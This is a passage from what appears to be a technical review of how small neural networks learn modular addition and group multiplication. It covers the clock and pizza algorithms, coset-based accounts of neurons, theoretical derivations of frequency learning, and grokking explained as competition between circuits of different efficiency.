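Later theory replaces the count of pieces with quantities calculated from the data. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) defines the bias as reliance on a low-dimensional projection of the input, and finds it in both the rich and lazy regimes. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2024) studies networks with small initial weights and a smoothed ReLU. While the weights are small, a neuron's growth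 depends on the same utility as in alternating gradient flows, calculated at the start of training. Tsoy and Konstantinov prove that the fastest-growing neurons cluster around the few directions where this utility is largest in absolute value, and that the others stay negligible. The data determine the number of these directions, however many neurons the network has. When the weights reach ordinary size, the network still behaves like one with a single neuron for each direction.

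They also follow training to zero loss on data with an XOR-like pattern, which no linear rule can classify. This analysis assumes that a four-neuron network converges as it does in their simulations. The simplicity bias becomes stronger in this last stage. They therefore suggest that networks trained to a very small loss might adapt less well to new tasks than networks stopped earlier, and their experiments with paired digits and photographs support this.

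## Which algorithms do trained networks use for modular addition?

Several teams have worked out how trained networks do modular addition, but they disagree about part of what they found.

### The rotation algorithm

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examined a one-layer transformer trained on 30 percent of the pairs for p = 113. Its embedding, which turns each input number into a list of 128 numbers, consisted almost entirely of sines and cosines at a few frequencies. The rest of the network used five of these frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

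For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/p, the angle between one number and the next. The algorithm has four steps:

1. The embedding places a at the point (cos wa, sin wa) on a circle, and b at (cos wb, sin wb).
2. The attention and neuron layers combine the two points, using the identities cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb and sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.
3. The output weights give each possible answer c the score cos w(a + b − c), which equals cos w(a + b) cos wc + sin w(a + b) sin wc. The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other.
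4. The network adds up the scores from all its frequencies.

Take p = 7 and the sum 3 + 6, for which the right answer is 2.

| | c = 2 | c = 1 or 3 | c = 0 or 4 | c = 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 |
| Frequency 3 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 |
| Frequencies 1 and 2 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 |
| All three | 3 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

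With one frequency, the right answer leads by only 0.38. Each frequency has a different runner-up, so adding a second frequency increases the lead to 1.60 and a third increases it to 3.50. Adding frequencies helps much more for p = 113, where the right answer beats the closest wrong answer by only 0.0015 at any single frequency (1 to 0.9985). With equal weight on the five frequencies above, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer, which is 16 away from it, scores about 2.6. A network could also widen a small lead by scaling up all its scores, but that requires larger weights, which weight decay discourages.

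Nanda and colleagues found several pieces of evidence for this account. Sums of cosines at the five frequencies explained 95 percent of the variance in the network's scores. For 433 of its 512 neurons, products of waves at a single frequency explained more than 85 percent of the variance. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70 percent. The last result is the most convincing, because if the account had missed something the network needed, removing it should have raised the loss.

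The rotation algorithm also appears outside transformers that read numbers as symbols. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image-generating network that adds numbers shown as pictures combines periodic features using the same identities.

### Clocks and pizzas

Step 2 needs multiplication, which a transformer can do with attention. For p = 59, *The Clock and the Pizza* compares a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention is constant and can therefore only add the two embeddings. The paper calls the rotation algorithm the clock and the second network's method the pizza.

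The pizza starts from the same circles but takes the midpoint between the two points:

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre. With p = 7 and frequency 1, the pairs 1 + 1, 0 + 2 and 3 + 6 all sum to 2 mod 7, and their midpoints lie on a line at 51 degrees. The first two midpoints are 1 and 0.62 from the centre, and the third is 0.22 from it on the opposite side.

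To find the answer, the network has to identify the line without regard to the side. Absolute values make this possible, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Doubling 51 degrees gives 103, the position of 2, and so does doubling the opposite direction, 231 degrees. ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value in pairs, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The resulting score is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c)

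which is the clock's score multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre. The right answer scores 1 for all three pairs in a clock, but 1, 0.62 and 0.22 in a pizza. A pizza is therefore weak on pairs that lie nearly opposite each other on the circle. Other frequencies can compensate. At frequency 2, for instance, the right answer to 3 + 6 scores 0.90.

Zhong and colleagues used two measurements to tell the algorithms apart:

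- Gradient symmetricity compares how an answer's score responds to small changes in the two embeddings. In a pizza only their sum matters, so the responses are identical and the measure is 1. In a clock, the effect of moving one point depends on where the other is. The constant-attention network scored 0.99 and the standard one 0.33.
- Distance irrelevance measures how much the right answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to its variation over all pairs. It is low in a pizza, where the difference determines the score. The two networks scored 0.17 and 0.85.

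They also calculated the scores directly from the circles. For each of the constant-attention network's three main circles, the pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance in the scores the network produced from that circle alone, and the clock formula explained about 75 percent. When restricted to these three circles, the network was right on 91 percent of pairs, while the standard transformer kept its perfect accuracy under the same restriction.

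Next they varied the strength of attention continuously by mixing the learned attention pattern with the constant one. At a width of 128, networks shifted from pizza to clock as the share of learned attention rose, and wider networks needed a larger share to shift. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width helps the linear layers more than it helps attention. But the architecture did not completely determine the outcome, because after several attempts they trained a network with ordinary attention and a width of 1,024 that clearly used the pizza algorithm.

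Many networks fit neither description. Among networks that got every held-out pair right, only 34 percent of one-layer transformers passed the paper's test for circular embeddings, compared with 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, which the paper does not explain. The test required the four main components of the embedding to be almost pure waves, so some networks that failed it may still have relied on waves.

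### Is there one algorithm or two?

According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, the clock and pizza algorithms are two versions of one scheme. The scheme is modelled on the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how a number can be identified from its remainders for several smaller divisors. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. So one can add modulo 91 by adding modulo 7 and modulo 13 separately, then finding the number below 91 that fits both results.

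A neuron can do something similar if its response follows a wave. For addition modulo 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every six numbers, so the neuron responds identically to all numbers with the same remainder modulo 6. These numbers form a coset. Modulo 67, which is prime, the wave never repeats exactly, but 0, 6 and 12 are still neighbours on the circle, so the neuron responds to them almost identically. The paper calls a run of such neighbours an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows the answer down to one of these sets, and several frequencies together identify the answer.

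The paper proves that a few frequencies are enough if the neurons' waves have the assumed form. If m frequencies are drawn at random and

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

then with probability at least ρ the right answer leads every other by more than δm, where n is the modulus. Setting ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.2, six frequencies are enough for n = 113, and 16 are enough for n = 1,000,000. In experiments, the number of frequencies in clocks, pizzas and ordinary networks did grow roughly as the logarithm of n. There was an exception, though. Networks with one hidden layer and no trained embedding learned all of the roughly n/2 available frequencies. Adding an embedding or another layer reduced this to a handful, and the paper does not know why.

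The evidence for a shared scheme comes mainly from neurons' inputs, measured before the ReLU. In the first layer of every design, a sum of one wave in a and one in b fitted them well:

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

Replacing the neurons with such fits usually left accuracy at 100 percent. The fits also needed a wave in a + b in later layers of transformers. These findings may be consistent with those of Nanda and colleagues, who fitted the neurons' outputs, because applying a ReLU to a sum of two waves creates products of those waves.

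The shared scheme predicts less than it seems to, because any ReLU neuron with a wave-shaped input of this kind will appear to confirm it. The wave is positive along an arc of its circle, and an arc is by definition an approximate coset. The researchers had first expected a more specific result, that networks would use exact cosets whenever n has suitable factors. With n = 66, the networks were biased toward frequencies that match exact cosets, but they often learned only one of these alongside others that matched no exact coset. The researchers then widened the hypothesis to include both exact and approximate cosets.

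Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues go further with the same formula and conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not occur in practice. If φ = ψ for every neuron, the neurons' inputs at one frequency depend only on the sum of the two points on the circle, and over all pairs they fill a flat disc, as in the pizza algorithm. If φ and ψ are independent, the inputs form a torus, a doughnut-like surface that needs four dimensions. Neither case gives the single circle that a clock would have after attention.

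In the clock network that Zhong and colleagues published, two dimensions captured over 99 percent of the variance in the neurons' inputs at one frequency, and those inputs formed a disc. In a network that received the two embeddings side by side instead of added together, they formed a torus. Judged by where neurons responded most strongly across many training runs, transformers with learned attention and those with constant attention were at least five times closer to each other than either was to the networks with side-by-side embeddings.

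Their appendices also include contrary evidence. Gradient symmetricity clearly separated the two kinds of transformer, although individual networks overlapped. Some neurons in transformers with learned attention also carried the wave in a + b that distinguishes a clock, and they describe attention as a weak source of nonlinearity. So the pure clock does seem to be an idealisation, and most first-layer neurons in both designs work like a pizza's. But learned attention measurably changes the computation, so calling them "the same algorithm" is an overstatement at this level of detail.

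The comparison also weakens the evidence from the original measurements. The side-by-side networks have no attention, yet they had low gradient symmetricity and high distance irrelevance, which were supposed to indicate a clock. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that both measures only detect whether φ and ψ differ.

### Matrices or cosets?

A similar dispute concerns other groups. A group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, known as S₅. Matrices can represent these operations, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining their operations. The smallest building blocks of these representations are called irreducible representations, which for modular addition are essentially rotations at a single frequency.

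*A Toy Model of Universality* generalises the rotation algorithm to any group. The network converts its inputs a and b into matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and scores each answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹. The trace is largest when c is the right answer. For a rotation, the trace equals 2 cos w(a + b − c), twice the score from modular addition.

In a network trained on S₅, traces from two representations explained 85 percent of the variance in the scores. Chughtai and colleagues also recovered the product matrices from the hidden neurons almost exactly. Removing the main representation's product terms raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is higher than the 4.79 that uniform guessing gives.

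In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same design on the same task and found neurons that test whether a rearrangement belongs to a coset, such as the 24 rearrangements that move the object in place 5 to place 1. The only sign of matrix multiplication they found was a one-dimensional representation that records whether a rearrangement is even or odd.

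One of their examples shows how a neuron can do this. The first rearrangement moves the object from place 5 to an intermediate place, and the second moves it to place 1 only if it is in the right intermediate place. The neuron has one number for each place: 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. It adds the number for the place the second rearrangement requires and subtracts the number for the place where the first puts the object. The total is zero exactly when the two places match. There are 25 combinations of starting and final place, and together they identify the whole rearrangement.

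Over 99 percent of neurons in Stander and colleagues' networks, some of which were trained on rearrangements of six objects, showed some concentration on cosets. In 126 of 128 networks trained on S₅, removing the other neurons left accuracy unchanged. Stander and colleagues also tested a consequence of their account. A ReLU neuron outputs zero for both a match and a negative total, whereas an absolute value would be zero only for a match. When they replaced every ReLU with an absolute value after training, accuracy remained perfect and the loss fell. They argue that the matrix account gives no reason to expect this result, and that the scores resemble traces only because the network in effect counts how many cosets two rearrangements share.

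Wu and colleagues found that each account describes part of one structure. The main representation of S₅ consists of 4 × 4 matrices, and there are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions that these matrices merely exchange with one another. Each neuron uses a pair of these vectors, b and b′, and a direction a shared by all the pairs. Its input is

bᵀρ(x)a − aᵀρ(y)b′

where x and y are now the two rearrangements. The matrices in this formula are the ones that Chughtai and colleagues saw. But each term can take only five values, because a matrix can only turn one of the five vectors into another. These are the discrete levels that Stander and colleagues saw, and the 25 pairs of vectors correspond to their 25 combinations.

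A proof program based on this account, of the kind described in the first section, ran three times faster than trying every input. The program gave no strong guarantee for just over half of the networks, so the account may still omit part of how those networks work.

*Interpreting deep neural networks trained on elementary $p$ groups reveals algorithmic structure* (McCracken, Ayestas Hilgert and colleagues, 2026) extends the coset view to lists of numbers added place by place modulo a prime. For example, modulo 5, (1, 4) + (3, 3) = (4, 2). The researchers report that neurons respond only on cosets, that the internal geometry is a torus, and that the overall algorithm is a multidimensional version of the Chinese remainder theorem. This supports an earlier conjecture by some of the same researchers that networks learn exact or approximate cosets for every group, although many kinds of group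 remain untested.

### What a theory would have to get right

Whether a theory predicts the right algorithm depends on how finely we distinguish algorithms. A theory that predicted waves at a few frequencies would be right whether a network learned a clock or a pizza. A theory that predicted a clock for standard transformers and a pizza for those with constant attention would have looked successful in 2023, but evidence from 2025 would count against it. A prediction of approximate cosets would be unlikely to be wrong, but it would add little to the prediction of waves.

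Even the coarsest description of a network's algorithm depends on the method of analysis. Earlier studies of modular multiplication found many frequencies, which suggested an algorithm unlike the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the large number came from applying a Fourier transform to the numbers in their usual order. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, and multiplying two of them adds their exponents. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. With the numbers ordered by exponent, a few frequencies were enough to describe the network, as with addition, and its algorithm was addition on a circle. A correct prediction that multiplication would use a few frequencies would therefore have looked wrong under the earlier analysis.

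Researchers on every side can measure a neuron's dominant frequency, the number of frequencies, and the relation between φ and ψ, whatever they call the algorithm.

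## Can the modular-addition algorithm be derived from the data and the training rule?

In all the accounts in the previous section, neurons respond to waves, usually at one frequency each. Several teams have tried to derive this from the task and the training rule. They start from different assumptions and derive different parts of the mechanism.

### Single frequencies from the largest margin

In 2023, Depen Morwani and others derived single-frequency neurons by analyzing where training ends rather than how it gets there. They studied a network whose neurons square their weighted sums, and looked for the weights with the largest margin for their size.

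The answer depends on how the size of the network's weights is measured. Doubling all the weights of a neuron with a quadratic activation, including its output weights, multiplies its output by eight. If size is the sum of squared weights, replacing a neuron that outputs 1 with two equal, smaller copies of the same total size reduces the combined output to 0.71. Morwani et al. instead summed the cubes of the neurons' lengths, where a neuron's length is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. With this measure, splitting a neuron this way leaves the output unchanged. The problem then reduces to finding the best individual neurons, each of which uses a single frequency.

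Gradient descent and weight decay favour a small sum of squares, not a small sum of cubes, so this derivation does not directly describe ordinary training. However, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that at the start of training, while the weights are tiny, the usual classification loss is approximately a constant minus the average margin, which Morwani's team maximised. This margin compares the right answer's score with the mean score of all the answers.

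### Frequencies learned one after another

The alternating gradient flows of Kunin and colleagues describe training from tiny initial weights. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) restates their result for modular addition as a special case of its own. The network receives each number *a* as a fixed list of *p* values shifted by *a* places. Some frequencies may be stronger in this list than others.

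A dormant neuron has the highest utility when it uses only one frequency. For two inputs, that utility is proportional to the cube of the frequency's strength in the list, so frequencies with strengths 1 and 0.8 have utilities in the ratio 1 to 0.51. The network therefore learns the stronger frequency first and the weaker one after a plateau.

Most experiments use a one-hot encoding, in which the list is a single 1 followed by zeros. Every frequency is equally strong in such a list, so the procedure predicts no order, and the random initial weights have to break the tie.

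### What each neuron learns

He et al. examine modular addition neuron by neuron. They trained a two-layer network with 512 ReLU neurons on all 529 input pairs for p = 23, using AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. The network applies the same input weights to both numbers in a pair. Because they held back no pairs, the experiment shows which features training produces but does not test generalisation.

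After training, each neuron's weights followed waves at a single frequency k. With w = 2πk/p as before, they were

input weight for the number j: α cos(wj + φ)

output weight for the answer c: β cos(wc + γ)

The output phase γ was always twice the input phase φ. All 11 frequencies appeared. Among neurons with the same frequency, the phases were spread evenly around the circle, and all the neurons had similar magnitudes α and β.

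The doubling follows from squaring. The square of cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) contains a wave in a + b with phase 2φ, and the output weights must have the same phase for the score to peak at the right answer. With γ = 2φ, a squared neuron adds the following to the score of answer c, up to a constant factor:

cos²(w(a − b)/2) × [cos w(a + b − c) + 2 cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a + b + c) + 4φ)]

Only the first term in the brackets favours the right answer. The other two are noise, but they depend on φ, so neurons with different phases can cancel them. Three neurons with phases of 0, 120 and 240 degrees are enough to cancel both exactly.

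The factor in front of the brackets remains. It is the square of the midpoint's distance from the centre in the pizza algorithm, so a single frequency is again weak on pairs that lie nearly opposite each other. With every frequency equally represented, He and colleagues show that the total score is proportional to

−1 + (p/2)[c = a + b] + (p/4)[c = 2a] + (p/4)[c = 2b]

where each bracket equals 1 if the statement is true modulo p and 0 otherwise. For 3 + 6 modulo 7, the right answer, 2, scores 2.5. The answers 6 and 5, which are twice 3 and twice 6, score 0.75 each, and all the others score −1.

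He and colleagues tested how much varied frequencies and phases help by building networks by hand, each with 128 neurons of equal strength. With all 11 frequencies and evenly spread phases, the loss was about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵. Using only one frequency raised it to 1.64. Keeping all the frequencies but confining the phases to a 72-degree range raised it to 4.82, which is worse than the 3.14 from guessing uniformly.

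They also replaced the ReLU in the trained network with other functions, without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100 percent with an absolute value, a square or a fourth power, but fell to about 4 percent, which is chance, with a cube or with no nonlinear function. A ReLU equals half its input plus half the absolute value of its input. When the phases are evenly spread, the half-input terms cancel across neurons, leaving the absolute-value terms that the pizza algorithm needs.

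### How a neuron's frequency wins

A random initial neuron contains every frequency. While the weights are small, He and colleagues show, each frequency in each neuron develops almost independently of all the others. For a squared neuron, it obeys

dα/dt = 2pαβ cos D

dβ/dt = pα² cos D

dD/dt = −p(4β + α²/β) sin D

Here D = 2φ − γ is the misalignment, which is zero when the output phase is exactly double the input phase. Good alignment speeds up growth, and larger magnitudes speed up alignment. If α and β start equal, the equations also give

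sin D = (sin D at the start) / (R(2R² − 1))

where R is the factor by which β has grown. A frequency that starts 90 degrees out of alignment is therefore only about 4 degrees out by the time β has doubled. The phase relation emerges while the weights are still tiny, long before the network gives useful answers.

After alignment, a frequency's magnitude grows at a rate roughly proportional to its square, the same runaway growth that lets one attention head outpace the others. Suppose two frequencies in a neuron start at the same size, one aligned and the other 90 degrees out of alignment. According to the solved equations, the aligned one becomes arbitrarily large by the time the other has reached about four times its starting size. The misaligned frequency would have to start about 21 percent larger to catch up. He and colleagues call this competition a lottery ticket mechanism because the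 initial weights determine which frequency wins.

Their proofs cover only part of this account. They assume squared neurons, tiny weights and training on every pair. The theorem on phase alignment also assumes that each neuron starts with a single frequency. The result on competition allows many frequencies but assumes they all start with the same magnitude. The best-aligned frequency then dominates with high probability. The evidence for the combined effect of magnitude and alignment comes from simulations.

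Squared neurons are also awkward to train in practice because they grow so unevenly that a few with favourable phases dominate the output before the rest have grown enough. ReLU networks reliably develop the expected features, but He and colleagues analyse only a single gradient step for them. That step keeps an aligned neuron's phase fixed but adds small amounts of other frequencies, at multiples of the original. The r-th multiple receives about 1/r² as much as the original, so the third receives about a ninth.

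In a ReLU simulation that began with one frequency per neuron, the input weights picked up only odd multiples of that frequency, while the output weights also picked up the second multiple. The theorem instead places the odd-only restriction on the output weights. Averaging the ReLU's output over all pairs with the same sum c gives a curve proportional to |cos(wc/2 + φ)|, which also contains even multiples, so the restriction seems to apply to the input weights, as in the simulation.

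### Starting from the statistics of the data

Wang and colleagues, who object to assuming waves from the start, derive them in four steps:

1. While the weights are small, they approximate each neuron's nonlinear function by the first two terms of its expansion, one proportional to the input h and one to h². The gradient then depends on the data only through simple statistics, such as how often each second number and answer occur together when the first number is x.
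2. In modular addition, knowing one of the numbers leaves every answer equally likely, so the leading terms from h cancel. The terms from h² depend on a table for each x, which contains 1/p wherever the answer equals x plus the second number, and zero elsewhere. Apart from the factor 1/p, this table is a cyclic shift, which moves every item in a list along by x places.
3. They look for lists that a shift only multiplies by a number, called eigenvectors. A wave is such a list, because moving it along by one place changes its angle by the same amount everywhere. A shift by x places is just x single shifts, so the same waves are eigenvectors of every shift.
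4. They rewrite the weights as sums of these waves. The equations then separate, giving each frequency its own small system.

In a network with separate weights for the two inputs, each neuron has three complex numbers at a given frequency. Let u and v describe its two sets of input weights and z its output weights, each with a size and an angle. They obey

du/dt = Kzv* − λu

dv/dt = Kzu* − λv

dz/dt = Kuv − λz

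The asterisk reverses the sign of an angle, K is a positive constant, and λ is the strength of weight decay. Under these equations, the angle of z approaches the sum of the angles of u and v. If both inputs share the same weights, this is the doubling rule. Without weight decay, the amplitude of each frequency would grow to infinity in a finite time, and the frequency with the shortest time comes to dominate the neuron. With weight decay, a neuron shrinks to zero if none of its frequencies grows fast enough.

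The second step implies that a network whose nonlinear function has no h² term should have trouble learning the rule, because the terms from h cancel. In experiments, tanh networks, which lack the h² term, got very few held-back pairs right, while squared and ReLU networks could generalise well with suitable weight decay. A ReLU can't be expanded in powers of h at zero, but it has the even part that mattered in He and colleagues' replacement test.

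The equations describe only the leading part of the gradient, and only for a particular range of weight sizes. Wang and colleagues compared this part with the real gradient during training and found a cosine similarity of 0.9 or more, where 1 means the same direction. Missing pairs and wrong labels add random errors to the equations, which average to zero over possible training sets.

For XOR, the same steps lead to different features. With the numbers 0 to 3, for example, taking the XOR with 1 swaps 0 with 1 and 2 with 3. This reverses every sign in the pattern (+, −, +, −) and leaves (+, +, −, −) unchanged, so both patterns are eigenvectors of this swap. For the numbers 0 to 63, the eigenvectors shared by all such swaps are 64 sign patterns, which form the Hadamard basis.

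Wang and colleagues trained a network on this larger task and measured how much of each neuron's weight lay on a single pattern. Within 200 passes through the data, some neurons were concentrated on one pattern, which was the same in all three sets of weights. These were the neurons that grew, as the theory predicts. The experiment tested the type of feature and the agreement between layers, but not which pattern each neuron would learn.

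### Groups in which order matters

The third step works because shifts commute, meaning their order doesn't affect the result. Operations such as rearranging objects generally do not commute, so they share no complete set of eigenvectors. Theorists instead split them into irreducible representations, which may be matrices rather than single waves. The waves of modular addition and the sign patterns of XOR are one-dimensional irreducible representations.

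He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, extend the neuron-level analysis to every finite group. They use squared neurons with separate weights for the two inputs. Each set of weights then corresponds to one matrix per irreducible representation. They prove that, with probability one over the random start, training brings each neuron to a state with two properties:

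- Its weights use a single irreducible representation, together with its complex conjugate if that is different.
- Its three matrices have rank one, and the output matrix is a positive multiple of the second input's matrix times the first's.

For modular addition, the matrices are single complex numbers, so multiplying them adds their angles, which gives the phase rule again. Rank one is a restriction only for larger matrices. A 4 × 4 matrix has 16 entries, but if it has rank one, two lists of four numbers are enough to describe it.

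The proof treats training as a climb on an energy function and classifies every point where the climb could stop. Apart from the states described above, these points are either saddles that training almost never reaches from a random start or points that it can reach only from exceptional starting weights. The proof doesn't single out a representation in advance, though the researchers chose to describe the weights in terms of representations.

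The theorem applies to an idealised form of training. It keeps each neuron's three sets of weights at a fixed length and approximates the loss in a way that holds while the network's scores are small. He and colleagues prove that training on the real loss stays close to this approximation for a limited time, but the theorem describes the limit of infinite time. In a second stage, they freeze the features and let only their scale grow, which drives the loss to zero if the network already ranks the right answer first. They prove that this condition holds for commutative groups and rely on experiments for other groups.

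The rank-one result helps explain what Wu and colleagues found inside networks trained to combine rearrangements. Marchetti and colleagues point out that it is essentially the same as the structure bᵀρ(x)a in those networks' neurons, where a and b are the two lists. But the theorem allows any a and b, so it does not predict the small set of vectors that the coset tests rely on.

### Longer sequences

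Marchetti and colleagues study a more general task in which a network receives k group elements and must output their product. Modular addition of two numbers is the case k = 2. They analyse two-layer networks with tiny initial weights, the squared error and a nonlinear function that is a polynomial of degree k. Using alternating gradient flows, they show that the network learns irreducible representations one at a time. The next one is always the remaining representation with the highest value of

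s^(k+1) / (Cn)^((k−1)/2)

Here s is the representation's strength in the input encoding, measured as the largest factor by which its matrix can stretch a vector. The representation's dimension is n, and C is 1 if the representation is real and 2 if it is complex.

For example, the symmetries of a triangle have two nontrivial representations. The one-dimensional representation records whether the triangle has been flipped, and the two-dimensional one describes the whole movement. Under a one-hot encoding both have the same strength, so the one-dimensional representation comes first, with a score 1.4 times as high for k = 2 and four times as high for k = 5. An uneven encoding can reverse the order. For k = 2, the two-dimensional representation comes first if it is more than about 12 percent stronger.

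In simulations with one-hot encodings and k from 2 to 5, the network learned the flip first, and the delay before it learned the other representation increased with k. But Marchetti and colleagues also used a different initial weight size for each k, and a different learning rate for k = 2 than for the other values, so the simulations support the predicted order better than they support the effect of k on the delay. In many of their other experiments, they chose encodings in which low-dimensional representations were also the strongest, so those results can't separate the effect of strength on the order from that of dimension.

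The derivation assumes that neurons keep the same representation while they reduce the loss together. Measurements during training suggest that this is approximately true, and closer to true when the initial weights are smaller. The choice of activation function matters, as the theory implies. ReLU networks learned much as polynomial ones did, and so did tanh networks for k = 3. For k = 2, where tanh lacks the necessary squared term, tanh networks seemed to learn several representations at once.

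Chughtai and colleagues looked for a preference for low-dimensional representations in networks trained on pairs (k = 2), with mixed results. Marchetti and colleagues suggest that the preference was hard to detect because the effect is small for k = 2. In the networks trained by He and colleagues, more neurons used high-dimensional representations than low-dimensional ones, which looks like the opposite preference.

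The two findings concern different quantities. Marchetti and colleagues predict which representation the network learns first when its weights start vanishingly small, while He and colleagues count how many neurons end up with each representation when the weights start at a fixed length. A representation of dimension n accounts for n² of a neuron's random starting values. For the 24 rearrangements of four objects, that is 9 values for each three-dimensional representation and 1 for each one-dimensional representation. High-dimensional representations therefore tend to start with more weight, and the competition amplifies their lead.

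A two-layer network also needs many neurons for long sequences, because it has to multiply k signals together using only sums and powers. Two squared neurons can multiply two signals:

xy = [(x + y)² − (x − y)²]/4

For k signals and neurons that compute k-th powers, each exact product takes 2^(k−1) neurons, and no smaller number will do. Marchetti and colleagues show that modular addition of k numbers needs no more than

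(k + 1) × 2^(k−1) × (p − 1)/2

neurons when p is odd. With p = 23, this is 66 neurons for two numbers and 2,464 for six. They trained 2,205 networks of different widths on sequences of two to six numbers, and the width at which training succeeded grew roughly as the formula suggests. Somewhat narrower networks often found good but imperfect solutions.

Deeper networks can avoid this growth by multiplying elements in pairs. A recurrent network, which reads a sequence one element at a time, can multiply k elements in about k steps with a width that does not depend on k. A network with several layers can combine neighbouring pairs in parallel, so eight elements take three layers. Marchetti and colleagues construct the weights for both networks by hand. They do not prove that training finds such solutions, although a recurrent network they trained did learn representations one at a time and mostly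 kept them separate between steps.

### What still depends on chance

The table lists what a theorist needs to know to predict each property of a two-layer network, within the assumptions of these derivations.

| Property | Information needed |
|---|---|
| Type of feature (waves, sign patterns or matrices) | Task and architecture |
| Relation between input and output phases | Task and architecture |
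| Order in which the network learns the features | The above, plus the input encoding |
| Share of neurons at each frequency | The above, plus the distribution of the initial weights |
| Frequency of a particular neuron | That neuron's actual initial weights |

For modular addition, the first two rows are explanations after the fact, because researchers had already seen the waves and the phase relation in trained networks. The XOR patterns and the order under uneven encodings are closer to predictions.

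The phases also help explain why the networks in the previous section that received the two embeddings side by side looked like clocks on the original measurements, despite having no attention. Wang and colleagues calculate that if the two input phases are independent and evenly spread, the average contribution of a ReLU neuron is proportional to cos w(a + b − c), which is the clock's score without the pizza's weak pairs. He and colleagues found such independent phases for a group of 15 elements, using separate input weights and 1,024 neurons. Independent phases also produce the torus that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues observed. The difference between clock-like and pizza-like networks, which seemed to require attention, may therefore require only separate input weights.

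When p is prime and the encoding is one-hot, no theory can predict from the task alone which frequencies a network will learn. Multiplying every number by 2 modulo 7, for instance, turns 3 + 6 = 2 into 6 + 5 = 4, which is also correct. This relabelling leaves the task unchanged, but a wave of frequency 1 in the new labels has frequency 2 in the old ones. Random initialization favors neither labelling, so every frequency is equally likely. Given the initial weights, the prediction can be quite specific, as in Wang and colleagues' test with p = 7.

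If each neuron is equally likely to learn any frequency, independently of the others, a wide network should use every frequency. With 512 neurons and 11 frequencies, the chance of missing even one is negligible. This matches McCracken and colleagues' networks with one hidden layer and no trained embedding, which is the design these derivations describe. Networks with a trained embedding use only a handful of frequencies, possibly because the embedding acts like an uneven encoding. Once it contains some frequencies more strongly than others, those frequencies become more useful to every neuron, so the neurons no longer learn their frequencies independently. None of these derivations covers an embedding that changes during training, so they do not explain why Nanda and colleagues' transformer used five of 56 possible frequencies.

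## What tips a network from memorising or a shortcut to a general rule?

Most of the derivations in the previous section assume that a network trains on every pair of numbers, so memorising the table and learning the rule give the same answers. When researchers hold back some pairs, a network often memorises first and learns the rule only much later. Alethea Power and colleagues reported this delay, known as grokking, in 2022. Researchers have since proposed several explanations, which differ on what weight decay contributes.

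### Memorising costs more as the data grow

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) describe grokking as a competition between a circuit that memorises the training examples and one that computes the rule. The usual classification loss keeps pushing the weights to grow even after the network gets every training example right, while weight decay shrinks them. Training therefore comes to favour the circuit that produces the same output scores with smaller weights, which they call more efficient.

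Grokking requires the rule circuit to be more efficient than the memorising circuit but slower to learn. Varma and colleagues tested this in a simulation where gradient descent adjusted the strengths of two fixed lookup tables, one correct on every input and the other correct only on the training examples. The simulation reproduced grokking. When they made the general table less efficient, the test loss never fell, and when both tables were learned at the same speed, it fell immediately.

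Whether memorising or a general rule is more efficient depends on the amount of training data. A rule gives the right answer to a new training example without storing anything more, but a memorising circuit has to store the example. There should therefore be a critical dataset size below which memorising is more efficient and above which the rule is.

They tested this on one-layer transformers that learned addition modulo 113. To measure how large the weights must be to memorise, they trained networks on random answers, which have no rule. To measure how large they must be to apply the rule, they used networks whose scores came almost entirely from Fourier waves. For scores of a given size, the memorising networks needed larger weights as the dataset grew, while the others needed weights of the same size. The weight size needed also varied considerably between random starts, possibly because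 some sets of frequencies need smaller weights than others.

More surprisingly, the theory also predicts that a network that has already learned the rule should lose it if training continues on fewer examples than the critical size, even though it gets all of those examples right. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They trained networks on all the pairs and then continued on subsets of different sizes. Below a certain size, accuracy on the other pairs fell sharply to almost zero. The strength of weight decay did not affect the final accuracy. They had predicted this too, because in their theory the critical size depends only on which circuit needs smaller weights to produce the same outputs. Other tasks gave similar results.

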